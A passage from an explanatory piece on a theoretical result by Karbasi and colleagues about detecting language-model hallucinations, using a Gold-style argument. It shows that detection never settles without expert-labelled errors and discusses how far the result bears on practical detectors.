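A simple case based on Gold's argument shows the difficulty. Suppose the model can produce every possible statement, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world, every statement is true. In each of the others, only the first n are true, for some n. If the detector receives the statements in order, it must eventually conclude that the model makes no errors, because that is correct in the first world. Suppose it does so after statement 50. The first 50 statements could then simply repeat, as they would in a world with only 50 truths, and the detector would have to reverse its conclusion. After that, statements 51, 52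 and so on can arrive until it switches back. This can continue indefinitely, so the detector never settles.

The problem goes away if the detector instead receives every possible statement in turn, each marked true or false by an expert. It can then report no hallucination until it receives a statement marked false that the model can produce, and report a hallucination from then on. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually come up on the list, as statement 51 would in the example. The method works for every list of worlds in which the statements can be numbered this way.

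Karbasi and colleagues argue that their impossibility result should apply even more strongly in practice, because their theoretical model assumes perfect data, unlimited computing time and statements that are clearly true or false. But the detector in the proof also lacks tools that real ones have, such as word probabilities, repeated answers and archives. The historian wants to know whether "Leeds" is false, but the theorem concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, and she already knows that hers does.

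The part about labelled errors is closer to practice, because the correctness probes described earlier also learn from answers that people or an answer key have marked right or wrong. But the proof gives no limit on how long detection takes, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many marked errors a detector would need. Until the detector is given a marked error that the model can produce, it will report that the model makes no errors, whether or not that is true.
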